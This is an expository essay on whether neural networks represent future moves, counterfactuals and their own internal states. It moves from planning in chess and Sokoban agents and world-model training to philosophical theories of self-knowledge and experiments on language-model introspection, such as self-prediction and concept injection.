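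A network may look ahead without acting on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences can override look-ahead in a chess network. A bad move therefore doesn't show that the network failed to look ahead, and a single good move is only weak evidence that it did. To establish look-ahead, researchers have to find representations of future moves in the activations and check that they affect the network's choice.

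Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied an agent that learned from rewards alone. The agent had no built-in simulator or planning procedure, but the paper reports evidence that it had learned to plan, both in Sokoban and in a small version of Pac-Man.

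*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a network in which some groups of artificial neurons, called channels, encode the directions in which an agent will push boxes across particular squares. The network extends these paths as it computes. On a very large level, the plan faded before it could extend beyond 10 to 15 squares, and the agent failed. After the researchers adjusted the network's weights, the agent was halfway through the level by step 100.

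Sokoban is a clearer case of a represented possibility than the rhymes. The channels correspond square by square to a route through the level, the network uses that route to choose moves, and the route can be wrong because a wall or another box is in the way. Skilled play alone would not establish any of this, because a network can perform a task without the general procedure the task seems to require. Other researchers have found, for example, that networks can do arithmetic by combining many separate rules of thumb.

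### Learning inside a simulator

Engineers can also train an agent on imagined situations. They first train a network, usually called a *world model*, to predict what happens after each action, and then train the agent on sequences that the world model generates. Hafner and colleagues' Dreamer 4 is one example. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), it trains an agent to play the game Minecraft inside a simulator learned largely from recorded video and actions.

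Each imagined sequence follows the same cycle. Starting from a state sₜ, the agent chooses an action aₜ, and the world model predicts the next state and a reward rₜ. Training adjusts the agent to increase the total

Σₜ γᵗrₜ

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because the world model is a neural network, an algorithm can calculate how changing an early action would affect rewards many imagined steps later.

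In *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025), the world model generates each sequence from a recorded starting state. Several networks predict the rewards, and their disagreement is used to measure how uncertain the predictions are. Sequence length varies at random, so the agent cannot learn tricks that work only when every episode has the same length.

The simulated sequences are among the clearest examples of counterfactual content. A sequence is correct if it matches what would have happened had the agent taken those actions. Designers can test this by letting the agent act and comparing the result. Such tests matter in practice because small errors add up over a sequence, and an improving agent reaches situations that were rare in the recordings. A system called World-VLA-Loop deals with these problems by feeding the updated agent's attempts back into the world model.

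The trained agent may not represent any of these possibilities. *World Models* (2026) describes such training as doing the work of planning in advance. The agent learns from many imagined sequences which actions tend to work, and can then act quickly without searching. A Minecraft agent that avoids lava because thousands of imagined falls ended badly may not represent a fall when it turns away. In that case its behaviour is a learned response, even though representations of possible falls helped to produce it during training.

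An agent can also keep using its simulator when it acts. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) presents Agima, in which a single model proposes actions, generates pictures of what it would see after each one, and reasons about them before choosing. The model first learned from examples of planning and was then rewarded only for completing tasks. This taught it when to explore further possibilities and which ones to consider. Imagination still helped the model in environments unlike those it trained on.

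Agima's pictures of actions it rejects are about situations that never occur, but they affect what it does. Training also gives them a plausible function, because Agima was rewarded when comparing imagined futures led to success. A teleosemantic theory could therefore count a picture of a door opening as false if the door would have stayed shut, even if Agima decides not to try it.

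## Whether beliefs about one's own workings are beliefs about the world

Unlike the situations in Agima's pictures of the actions it rejects, a system's own states do occur, but they occur inside the system that would represent them. Suppose Ana believes that the cup is blue, and also believes that she believes this. Her second belief is a *second-order representation*, a state that represents another state of the same system.

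Someone who asks whether Ana's belief is about the world might be asking whether its subject matter is part of the world, whether she forms it the way she forms her other beliefs, or whether it can be wrong in the same way as those beliefs. These questions may have different answers.

### Whether the subject matter is part of the world

There is a simple argument that beliefs about one's own workings are beliefs about the world, since those workings are part of the physical world. If Ana believes that her heart is beating fast, what her heart is doing makes her belief true or false, and a doctor could check it. Her brain is as physical as her heart, so the same applies to her beliefs about her brain. Similarly, a robot vacuum may keep a record of its battery's charge as well as a map of the floor. A record of 30% is wrong if the charge is 10%, just as the map is wrong if it shows a chair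 where there no longer is one.

Ana's belief about her belief complicates this argument because it is about more than neurons. It attributes a content to one of her states, and on many theories that content depends on things outside her head. Suppose Dennett's vending machine had a display that showed "I am detecting a US quarter" whenever the machine was in state Q. Once the machine was detecting quarter-balboas in Panama, the display would be wrong, and nobody could discover the mistake by inspecting the machine's insides.

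The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) describes a puzzle of this kind that Paul Boghossian raised in 1989. If a state is a particular belief partly because of its relations to other things, Ana cannot learn what she believes by observing the state alone. She might infer it, but then she seems to have no special access to her own mind. Tyler Burge and others reply that one can recognise a state without identifying those relations. One way would be to reuse the state's content. For example, if the display had copied Q instead of showing English words, its meaning would have changed in Panama along with Q's.

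Boghossian's puzzle is about how Ana could know what she believes. It gives no reason to think that her beliefs lie outside the world.

### Inner sense

David Armstrong thought that people know their own minds through a "self-scanning process" that works somewhat like perception. In his view, a mechanism in the brain takes a mental state as input and produces a representation of it. This process has no sense organ, and noticing a belief involves no sensation, but the link between the state and its representation is an ordinary causal one. It could therefore fail, leaving a person with a false belief about what they believe.

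On this view, people's scanners only happen to point at their own minds. Armstrong accepted that a scanner could in principle be connected to someone else's mind, which would make that person's thoughts directly available. Researchers have built something similar for neural networks. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes an "activation oracle", a model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language.

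Sydney Shoemaker denied that self-knowledge is like perception. A rational person can be blind, so if self-knowledge were a kind of inner sight, a rational person could also be "self-blind", having ordinary beliefs and pains but unable to recognise them. He argued that this is impossible. A self-blind person would be liable to judge "It's snowing, but I don't believe that it is". She could not tell other people what she believed, so she could not cooperate with them. She might watch herself take an aspirin without grasping that she was in pain. Shoemaker concluded that for a rational creature with the concept of belief, believing something partly consists in believing that one believes it.

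If he is right, Ana's belief about her belief does not exist independently of the belief it is about, the way her belief about the cup exists independently of the cup. Amy Kind replies that even if every rational creature has self-knowledge, they might get it by inner sense. Others doubt that people are as rational as the argument requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Kate, who trusts her mother but believes a therapist who tells her that she doesn't. Kate is wrong about her own attitude, though she did not reach her view by looking inward.

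Shoemaker's argument would not apply to a robot vacuum, which has no concept of belief and could have a map without any record of having one. It is harder to say whether the argument applies to a language model that uses the word "believe" fluently but, like most of the models Zheng and colleagues tested, does not consistently connect the word with what a speaker would assert.

### Answering by looking at the world

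Gareth Evans pointed out that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same evidence you would if they asked whether there will be one. You think about armies and alliances, not about your own mind. Philosophers call this method *transparency*, because you look through the belief to what it is about.

In his half of *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (Byrne and Boyle, 2011), Alex Byrne treats the method as an inference:

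p, therefore I believe that p

Anyone who infers "I believe there is life on Mars" from "There is life on Mars" reaches a true conclusion, because nobody can infer something from a premise without believing the premise. This is so even though the argument looks hopeless, since life may exist on Mars without anyone believing that it does. The premise can also be false. A man who believes he will meet a beautiful stranger only because a fortune-teller told him so can still infer correctly that he believes it.

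The method also explains *privileged access*, the idea that people can know their own states in a way that an outside observer can't. The method is unreliable for other people's beliefs, since inferring that André believes something from the fact that it is true is often a mistake. Byrne calls this kind of access "peculiar" and uses "privileged" for the separate claim that people are more likely to be right about their own minds than about other people's.

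Several critics doubt that people know their beliefs this way. Nishi Shah and David Velleman object that thinking about the chances of war may produce a new belief instead of revealing an old one. Byrne replies that his method is not meant to show what someone believed before they examined the evidence. Nor does it always involve weighing evidence, since someone may simply recall that Obama was born in Hawaii and infer that they believe it. Markos Valaris argues that moving from *p* to "I believe that p" is not a genuine inference, because genuine inferences also work from suppositions. If Ana supposes that the cup is green, she can infer that it is not red, but not that she believes it is green.

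A language model could use Evans's method to answer "Do you believe that Canberra is in Australia?" It would need only the states that let it answer "Is Canberra in Australia?" and a tendency to add "I believe". Its answer would be about one of its own states, but no part of the model would have inspected that state.

Conclusions reached in this way cannot be false, but they can still be representations. Crispin Wright holds that error "has to be possible, if a genuine exercise of concepts is involved", and most theories of content make a similar demand. A thought meets this demand if it can be false when reached by some method, even if another method always makes it true. Kate's case shows that someone who relies on a therapist can have a false belief of the form "I believe that p", so the same thought still has content when someone reaches it by a safer method.

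### Inference and expression

Peter Carruthers thinks that people work out their own attitudes with the same "mindreading" system they use on others. The system evolved for social life, and people later turned it on themselves. Its evidence includes their behaviour, feelings and the words they hear in their heads. Krista Lawlor gives the example of Katherine, who stands by her son's crib and finds herself thinking "have another". The words might express a real wish for another child or just a daydream. To find out, Katherine imagines holding a newborn and notices that this makes her happy.

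This account makes beliefs about oneself most like other beliefs, since they rest on evidence that can be misread. In a study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people chose between identical products. Their choices seemed to depend on the products' positions, but the participants attributed them to quality. Wilson later limited the lesson to the unconscious causes of decisions and allowed that people may have privileged access to the conscious ones.

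A chatbot can also draw conclusions about itself from what it has written in a conversation. Anyone who reads the conversation has the same evidence, so a chatbot that knew itself only in this way would have no privileged access to its own states. People can also use their feelings and silent speech as evidence about themselves.

*Expressivists* compare "I'm in pain" to a wince. On the most radical version of their view, which some attribute to Wittgenstein, such statements are no more true or false than a wince, so they don't express beliefs about anything. This is hard to accept, because "I'm in pain" can appear in arguments, and if Ana says it truly, her doctor can truly say that she is in pain. Dorit Bar-On keeps the comparison but holds that these statements, which she calls avowals, are true or false. On her account, Ana's happiness leads her to say "I'm so happy!" without first judging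 how she feels.

If Bar-On is right, an avowal can be true without resting on self-observation, but it must come from the state it mentions. When a chatbot writes "I'm happy to help", it may be repeating a polite phrase that it would produce whatever state it was in. The sentence would then express no state, and could be true only by luck.

### A learner that predicts itself

None of these views explains how a system acquires ideas such as *belief* and *awareness*. Steven Byrnes, who writes about the brain and AI safety, proposes an answer in the blog series *Intuitive Self-Models*. He thinks the brain has a learning algorithm that builds models to predict incoming data. These include models of trucks, shoes and birds, and of the brain's own workings.

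A purely passive observer would not need to model itself. If a baby only watched, she could learn to expect cars near streets, and her idea of a car would become active only in response to something outside her. But people also think about cars because they have decided to go for a drive, and their thoughts affect what they see and hear next. Someone thinking about pencils is more likely to talk about pencils, look at them and pick one up. A learner would make worse predictions if it ignored this, so it has a reason to represent which ideas are active in its own brain.

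Byrnes argues that the ordinary concept of awareness comes from the brain's model of itself. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has a limited capacity, so nobody can study a legal document and try to remember a friend's name at the same moment. The model represents this limit as a container that things can be "in".

The model is only partly accurate. When Ana hears the word "smile", her brain cannot identify the word until most of it has arrived, but she later remembers hearing "smile" from the start. Her brain's activity at each moment differs from its later reconstruction of that moment, but her self-model has only one stream of experience. Byrnes concludes that there may be no answer to what she was really experiencing after the first tenth of a second.

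According to Byrnes, beliefs about one's own workings come from the same kind of learning as beliefs about trucks. The argument applies less well to a language model in pretraining. The next word of a web page does not depend on the model's activations, so the model is close to Byrnes's passive observer. Modelling the writer helps it predict the next word more than modelling itself would. Once a model produces text and then continues it, its own states help determine what it reads next, so modelling them becomes more useful.

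### Graziano's robot and the apple

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano gives a more specific account of a self-model. Graziano (2016), in *Consciousness Engineered*, imagines building a robot in stages:

1. The robot receives light from an apple and builds a simplified model of its shape, colour and location.
2. A language system lets it search this model and answer questions. It can report that there is a red apple, but if someone asks whether it is aware of the apple, it finds no information about awareness or about itself.
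3. A model of the robot's body and history lets it answer questions about itself. It still has no information about any relation between itself and the apple.
4. The last addition is a model of its *attention*, the process that strengthens some signals at the expense of others and handles them in more depth.

Graziano calls this last model an *attention schema*. It helps to control attention, as the brain's model of the body helps to control movement. It leaves out neurons and competing signals because the robot doesn't need those details, and it describes attention as a kind of mental grip on things. So when the robot is asked about its relation to the apple, it says that it has a "mental possession" of the apple, one with no physical properties. Graziano thinks that people claim to have subjective experience for the same reason.

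A representation can be incomplete without being false. A street map that omits the sewers is incomplete, but it may be false if it marks a street as having no sewers. The robot's schema is incomplete because it leaves out the mechanism. The robot makes an error when it goes on to claim that its hold on the apple isn't physical.

The schema can also be wrong about what the robot is attending to. In experiments, people have attended to things without being aware of them, which Graziano interprets as the schema failing to update. He predicts that attention will then be less stable and easier to disrupt, just as people control an anaesthetised arm less well when they cannot feel where it is. The schema therefore has a function and can fail at it, as Shea's theory requires of a representation, even though what it represents is a process in the same brain.

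A self-model may also change the system it describes. *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (2024) reports that networks given the extra task of modelling themselves became simpler, and more so when training put more weight on that task. A network can evidently learn to predict itself better partly by becoming easier to predict.

### The apple in the cupboard

If awareness were a container, its contents should be in it however we describe them. If the apple in Ana's cupboard is the one her neighbour grew, then the apple her neighbour grew is in the cupboard. But awareness is like belief in the example of the aunt's present. If Ana doesn't know that her neighbour grew the apple, the apple can be in her awareness without "the apple her neighbour grew" being in it. A reader asked Byrnes how his account explained this difference.

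Byrnes replied that a thought about what is in awareness is about which concepts are active in the cortex. The concept of the apple in the cupboard and the concept of the neighbour's apple are different patterns of brain activity, so one can be active without the other. He compared them to an online map that mistakenly lists one restaurant twice, as "KFC" and as "Kentucky Fried Chicken".

As the reader pointed out, this explains why the two thoughts differ, but not what makes either of them about the apple. Byrnes doubted that there was any deep general answer. He thought that "about" is useful in clear cases and that arguing over unclear ones is like arguing over whether viruses are alive. That may be a reasonable attitude for someone studying the brain's algorithms, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement between theories of content.

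A system can represent one of its own states under two descriptions without knowing that both describe the same state, just as it can with an apple. Ana may wonder whether the worry that woke her last night is the one she has now. A language model might read a research paper about a direction in its own activations and have no way to tell that the same direction was active as it read. These cases cast doubt on the reader's further suggestion that thoughts about one's own thoughts are different because we always know whether two of them are the same.

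### Varying with a state and representing it

In any network, later states depend on earlier ones and so carry information about them. If that were enough for second-order representation, every layer would represent the one before it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) gives the example of a model that judges whether a review is positive. The model gets its answer from its internal states, but nobody thinks it is reflecting on them.

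Suppose that state *r* represents a cup as red, and that a later state *s* varies with *r*. Then *s* also varies with the colour of the cup, and it could represent either that the cup is red or that the system represents the cup as red. If *r* is mistaken and the cup is blue, *s* is false on the first interpretation and true on the second. How the system uses *s* helps to show which interpretation is right. If *s* guides a gripper towards red cups, it is probably about the cup. If *s* makes the system check its camera whenever *r* conflicts with an earlier reading, there is a better case that it is about *r*.

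An accurate report about a system's own workings does not show that the system represents them. Singh and colleagues imagine a mechanism that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation vector exceeds a threshold. If tampering usually makes the vector longer, the report will usually be right, but the mechanism may represent nothing about tampering. They compare it to a bimetallic strip, which bends as the temperature changes. Calling the strip a representation of temperature adds no explanation unless something uses the strip to stand for the temperature.

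They suggest three kinds of evidence that a state is about the model's own processing:

- It responds to the whole range of cases that its supposed content covers. A state that means "my processing is abnormal" should respond to different kinds of abnormality.
- Other parts of the model use it as information about the model's processing, for example to express more doubt.
- It follows what it is supposed to represent, even when the usual cue is missing or misleading. In the example, researchers could tamper with the activations without lengthening the vector, or lengthen it without tampering.

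Like the tests for states about Paris or grammatical number, these cannot exclude every more complicated content without an appeal to the state's function.

### Four things a language model might say about itself

Jack Lindsey points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) that a model can correctly say "I am a transformer" without examining itself, because its developers trained it to say so. A transformer is the kind of network described earlier, built from layers with attention. The claim is about the world, and the model learned it the same way it learned facts about Canberra, just as Ana may know her blood type from a card. The claim would be false if the developers had used a different design, which could happen if the training documents described an earlier model.

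When a model says "I am 80% confident", it could be making a claim about its present state, which is false if its credence is really 0.5, or about its reliability, which is false if it is right much less than 80% of the time when it says this. Models have internal information about one kind of uncertainty. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) sorted a model's activations by the entropy of its next-token probabilities and found that the averages lay in order along a curve. It also found that the model's representation of surprise, meaning how improbable it had found the token it just read, affected this entropy. But uncertainty about the next token need not be doubt about a fact.

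A model's report "I am thinking about Paris" is false if no state that represents Paris is active. It can also be true by accident, for example if the model says it in every conversation and this one happens to be about France. Lindsey therefore also requires that the report depend on the state, and that the model register the fact about its state internally before reporting it. Researchers have begun to test this by altering activations, though *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that accurate answers alone often cannot establish introspection.

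A model might say, "If you asked me for the capital of Texas, the second letter of my answer would be *u*." This is false if the model, when asked, answers "Houston" or "Dallas". To get it right, the model could work out its answer, "Austin", and check the second letter. Singh and colleagues call this *self-simulation*. It may give the model an advantage over an outsider, who has to guess what the model would say, but it doesn't require the model to represent any of its own states. The model answers a question about itself by answering a question about Texas, as someone using Evans's method would.

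### Predictions that affect their own truth

A prediction about oneself can change what happens. Suppose a model predicts that it will answer "yes" with probability *p*, and that making this prediction raises the chance of "yes" to 0.2 + 0.5p. If it predicts 0.8, the chance is only 0.6. If it predicts 0, the chance is 0.2. The prediction is accurate only if

p = 0.2 + 0.5p

which gives p = 0.4. A model that kept replacing its prediction with the resulting chance would go from 0.8 to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45, halving its error each time.

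Other cases have more than one accurate prediction, or none. If the chance of "yes" always equals the predicted probability *p*, every prediction is accurate. If the model says "no" whenever it has given "yes" a probability of at least 0.5, and says "yes" otherwise, no prediction is accurate.

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* uses such beliefs to define action. On this proposal, actions are among the beliefs that become more likely to be true because the system holds them. "I grab that glass of water" is an example if believing it reliably leads to grabbing the glass, but "The sun will rise" is not. "I will be hydrated" also becomes more likely when believed, but only because believing it leads to drinking, so the proposal adds a condition to separate actions from their consequences.

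Victoria McGeer similarly argues that people are good at predicting themselves partly because they can make their predictions come true. Someone who says "I want to go to the beach" commits to acting accordingly, and can make their behavior fit the statement by going when the chance arises.

A belief can affect what it describes and still be about the world. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause it to fail, but their belief is still about the bank. In the example with one accurate prediction, a model that predicts 0.8 is wrong. When every prediction would come true, however, evidence cannot favour one over another, so the system has to choose an answer, and its "prediction" works more like a decision.

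### What "I" refers to in a chatbot

When Ana says "I", she refers to Ana. Murray Shanahan's *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) lists several things a chatbot's "I" might refer to. It could be the underlying model, meaning the network's design and weights, or the running process that generated the word. Since one process may serve many users at once, it could also be all of the model's concurrent instances, or only the one talking to the current user. Or it could be the model together with the saved state of a single conversation.

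If a chatbot works by simulating a helpful assistant, its "I" might instead refer to that character, as the "I" of an actor playing Hamlet refers to Hamlet. Some of its statements about itself would then be true only in the story. Ruyant similarly thinks that a conversation with a chatbot is a kind of fiction.

A system's statement about itself can be true or false depending on what "I" refers to. "I am a transformer" is true of the underlying model and perhaps of each instance. "I am thinking about Paris" may be true of one instance while another is processing a recipe, but it cannot be true of the weights alone, because they stay the same whatever the model is processing. A prediction about "my" answer may be right for this conversation and wrong for the next, because the earlier text is different. "I will remember this tomorrow" is false of the weights if nobody trains the model overnight,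 but it may be true of the model together with the saved conversation, if the user opens that conversation again.

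## Testing whether self-reports describe internal states

A language model can describe itself correctly without using the state it describes. For example, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues asked models to judge their own *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the program running a model picks each token. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026), the models' answers followed the style of what they had just written. A model usually reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. A different model that read the same text could judge the temperature just as well.

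Song, Lederman and colleagues therefore reserve the word "introspection" for processes that tell a system about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could find out with the same amount of computation or less. Singh and colleagues set two conditions:

- *Privileged access*: the report depends on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone.
- *Second-order computation*: the report comes from second-order representations.

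If a correct report fails the first condition, the model may have inferred it from text. A report that meets the condition could still come from a mechanism that responds to unusual processing in the model without representing the state that triggered it.

### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own answers better than another model can. They trained Llama 70B on 30,000 questions about some property of the answer it would give, such as the answer's second letter. They also trained GPT-4o on the same number and mix of questions about Llama's answers, then tested both models on new material.

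Llama predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8% of the time. Similarly, GPT-4o predicted its own answers with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's answers hardly helped, since its accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

The trained models also predicted how often they would give each answer, although their training examples included only the most likely one. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should predict "a" as the second letter 70% of the time. For Llama, a measure of the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after training on its own answers. Training a different model on Llama's answers reduced the gap only to 21.3.

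The advantage did not extend to every question. When predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, models did no better than always guessing the most common outcome. GPT-4o was also slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would give in to pressure such as "Are you sure?" (76.5% against 74.5%).

These failures fit the idea that the models used self-simulation, which might work for one word but not for a whole review. If so, their success is evidence of privileged access but not of second-order computation.

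Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model may predict itself well merely because nothing resembles it more closely. They tested 21 open models without any special training. For pairs of sentences that differed in grammar, they measured each model's preference directly from the probabilities it gave them:

Δ = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

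Researchers asked a model which of two sentences was better English, and checked how well its answers matched its own preferences and those of other models. Some of the other models differed from it only in their random starting weights.

A model's answers matched the preferences of a very similar model about as well as they matched its own. This was also true when the researchers asked which word was more likely to come next. The models usually identified the grammatical sentence whichever way the researchers tested them, so they had understood the questions. Their answers seem to have come from general knowledge of English rather than from the probabilities they would use to write it.

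The two studies are compatible, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and asked about different things than the other study did. One of their experiments also partly answers the objection about similarity. They trained GPT-4o further on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, which changed its behaviour on other questions too. Where its answer had changed, its predictions about itself matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%, even though the two versions were closely related.

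### Labels computed from a model's own activations

In neurofeedback, people watch a readout of their own brain activity and learn to regulate it. Li Ji-An, Huadong Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted the method to language models. Their reporting test works as follows:

1. The model reads sentences about everyday actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried".
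2. The researchers compute a number from its activations for each sentence. They use either a probe for moral wrongdoing or one of the directions along which the activations vary most.
3. They sort the sentences into two groups by this number and label them.
4. In a fresh run, the model sees some labelled sentences and has to label a new one.

Models did better than chance, and Li Ji-An and colleagues concluded that the models could monitor their own activations. But a model could also succeed by noticing that one group of sentences describes bad behaviour. Singh and colleagues tested this by shuffling the moral labels before training the probe, so that it read a direction unrelated to morality. The models' accuracy then fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

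For the other kind of label, they trained simple classifiers on the vectors that enter the first layer, before the model has done any processing. These classifiers matched or beat the models, so the original results are not evidence of privileged access. The results with shuffled labels do not prove that models lack such access, because a model might have access to some directions in its activations but not to an arbitrary one.

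Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, studied conflicting beliefs, such as when a model has learned that the capital of France is Paris but then reads a text that puts it in Rome. They measured how strongly the model's activations favoured each answer, sorted the results into three labelled groups, and asked the model to predict the group. The models were right 42% to 54% of the time. Singh and colleagues' classifiers were given only the initial vectors for the two names, such as "Paris" and "Rome", and were right 48% to 57% of the time.

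Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also found that injecting a vector for the wrong answer changed the model's prediction in the expected direction. This shows that the vector affects the report, but if the model estimates the label from the two names, changing its representation of one name would change its estimate too.

Other experiments ask models to control their activations. Li Ji-An and colleagues reported that models could do this, but their models could produce a "moral" pattern of activations just by writing about kindness. Aoki and colleagues ruled this out by making the model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn they gave the model a score from 0 to 100, which it had to maximise without knowing how they calculated it. Some scores rewarded activations that a probe classified as positive, some rewarded negative ones, and some were random. In one set of results, the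 activations became more positive under all three kinds of score. Some comparisons across four models showed an effect of the feedback, but it was small and inconsistent.

*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) separates two ways a model could control its activations. The model could choose which sentences to write based on its activations, or it could change how it processes a sentence, regardless of who wrote it. Having another model write the sentences rules out the first. The study found limited control.

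### Concept injection

Jack Lindsey's method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* avoids labels that a model could work out from the text. He recorded a Claude model's activations after prompts such as "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for other words. This gave a vector *v* for each concept. He then told the model that he might inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it noticed one. On some trials he added the vector to its activations *h* at a chosen layer:

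h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. The text was the same whether or not he injected anything.

Lindsey counts a self-report as introspective awareness if it meets four criteria:

- *Accuracy*: the description is correct.
- *Grounding*: the description would have been different if the state had been different.
- *Internality*: the state influences the description inside the model, and not through text the model has already written.
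- *Metacognitive representation*: the model registers a fact about its state, and does not just turn the state into words.

The last criterion is why he asked whether the model noticed anything. A model that says "I am thinking about love" may have started an ordinary sentence, with an injected "love" vector influencing only the last word. Answering "yes" requires another step, because nothing about love or bread suggests that a researcher has injected something.

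At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported noticing something before it mentioned the concept. After he injected "ocean", one response that counted as a failure was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, the model might produce nonsense or claim to see a speck of dust.

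He also checked whether injections simply made the model say "yes" more often, and found no increase on unrelated questions whose answer was normally "no". When he let the model choose a concept to discuss if it noticed nothing, it still succeeded on 18% of trials, so it was not claiming to notice a thought just to talk about the concept.

Another experiment tested whether models use their earlier activations when they aren't asked about them directly. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's answer and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had injected the "bread" vector into its activations before that point, Claude tended to accept the word as intended. This is good evidence that the model compares what it wrote with its earlier activations, although it could do this without representing those activations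 as its intentions.

Lindsey acknowledges that he did not show metacognitive representation directly. His results satisfy the condition of privileged access, but a mechanism that detects unusual processing might explain them.

### Noticing a change without identifying it

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated the injection experiment in March 2026 with two large open models, one Qwen and one Llama. According to Singh and colleagues, they concluded that models can tell that something is unusual without being able to identify the injected concept. In tests with 821 concepts, Qwen detected up to 53.9% of injections and Llama up to 31.7%, with no false alarms. But the rate of correct naming was only about 13%, and most of the wrong guesses were "apple".

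Qwen's wrong guesses about an injected concept, such as trumpets, appeared about 12 words into its answers, while right ones often came later, after about 43 words for some injections. If the model recognised the concept when it detected the injection, it should be able to name it immediately. In another test, the researchers injected the concept only while the model read the prompt. The model detected these injections about as often, but correctly named far fewer of the concepts. Correct names therefore seem to depend partly on the vector continuing to push the model towards the concept as it writes.

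A self-report may show that a model has detected something in its internal state without showing what it detected. Lindsey's results fit a similar pattern. A version of Claude Opus 4 with different post-training sometimes reported thoughts that nobody had injected, and the words it most often named were "apple" and "elephant".

Lederman and Mahowald also considered a more ordinary explanation, that the injection makes the prompt look improbable to the model and the model reports this improbability. They found that this could explain some of the behaviour but not all of it, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

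### Trials that alter only the prompt

A model that can detect only that something is unusual might also react to unusual text. Singh and colleagues added "gaslight" trials, in which they made no injection and began the prompt with an instruction such as "You are obsessed with X."

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result, with few false alarms on ordinary trials. But when the only available answers were an injection or nothing unusual, they often classified gaslight trials as injections. Adding a third option, for a manipulated prompt, did not solve the problem. Llama scored near chance and answered "injection" too often, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also passed the original test and failed the one with three options.

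These results count more strongly against the claim that the models detect *injections* than against the claim that they represent their own states. As Singh and colleagues point out, a system might represent its state without knowing whether a prompt or a researcher caused it. A report of unusual processing might even be correct on both kinds of trial. The experiment shows that a model could pass Lindsey's test using only a general signal that something is unusual, but it doesn't show that the models have nothing more than this signal.

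In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed an earlier part of the conversation, then stopped the injection and asked whether they had injected anything. The model could therefore detect the injection only from stored results of its earlier processing. With a simple question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also explained how introspection might work in such models, sensitivity to the injection rose to 39.9%, while false positives increased by only 0.6%. Intermediate layers carried clear signs of the injection even when the model answered "no".

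The study rules out a direct effect of continued injection on the answer. An alarm could still explain the result if its evidence remains in the stored activations.

### How the alarm works

Macar and colleagues traced what happens inside Gemma-3-27B after an injection. They found two groups of features:

1. *Evidence carriers*, in the layers just after the injection, become more active as the injection gets stronger. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and different concepts activate different ones.
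2. *Gate* features, in later layers, normally push the model to answer "no". The evidence carriers suppress them, which allows the model to answer "yes".

When the researchers returned the leading gates to their normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from an injection into an ordinary run, the model falsely reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. When they made the model assume that a concept had been injected, restoring the gates reduced its success at naming the concept only from 57.7% to 46.2%. This smaller drop supports Lederman and Mahowald's separation of noticing from naming.

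The model's detection of injections involves more than responding to concepts that happen to favour "yes". If detection relied on a single direction in the activations, pushing them one way along a line might trigger a report, but pushing them the opposite way should not. Yet for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported an injection when the activations were pushed either way.

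The ability to detect injections came from posttraining. Before posttraining, Gemma reported an injection about as often when there was none as when there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, reliable detection first appeared after *preference training*, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Training on good responses alone did not produce it, and no particular subject in the training data was necessary.

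According to theories such as Shea's, what the gates represent depends on why training preserved them. Preference training did not reward Gemma for detecting injections, so detecting them is unlikely to be the gates' function. The gates may instead help determine when the model should answer "no". In that case, the injection triggers a mechanism that developed for something else, as the pellet triggers the frog's tongue.

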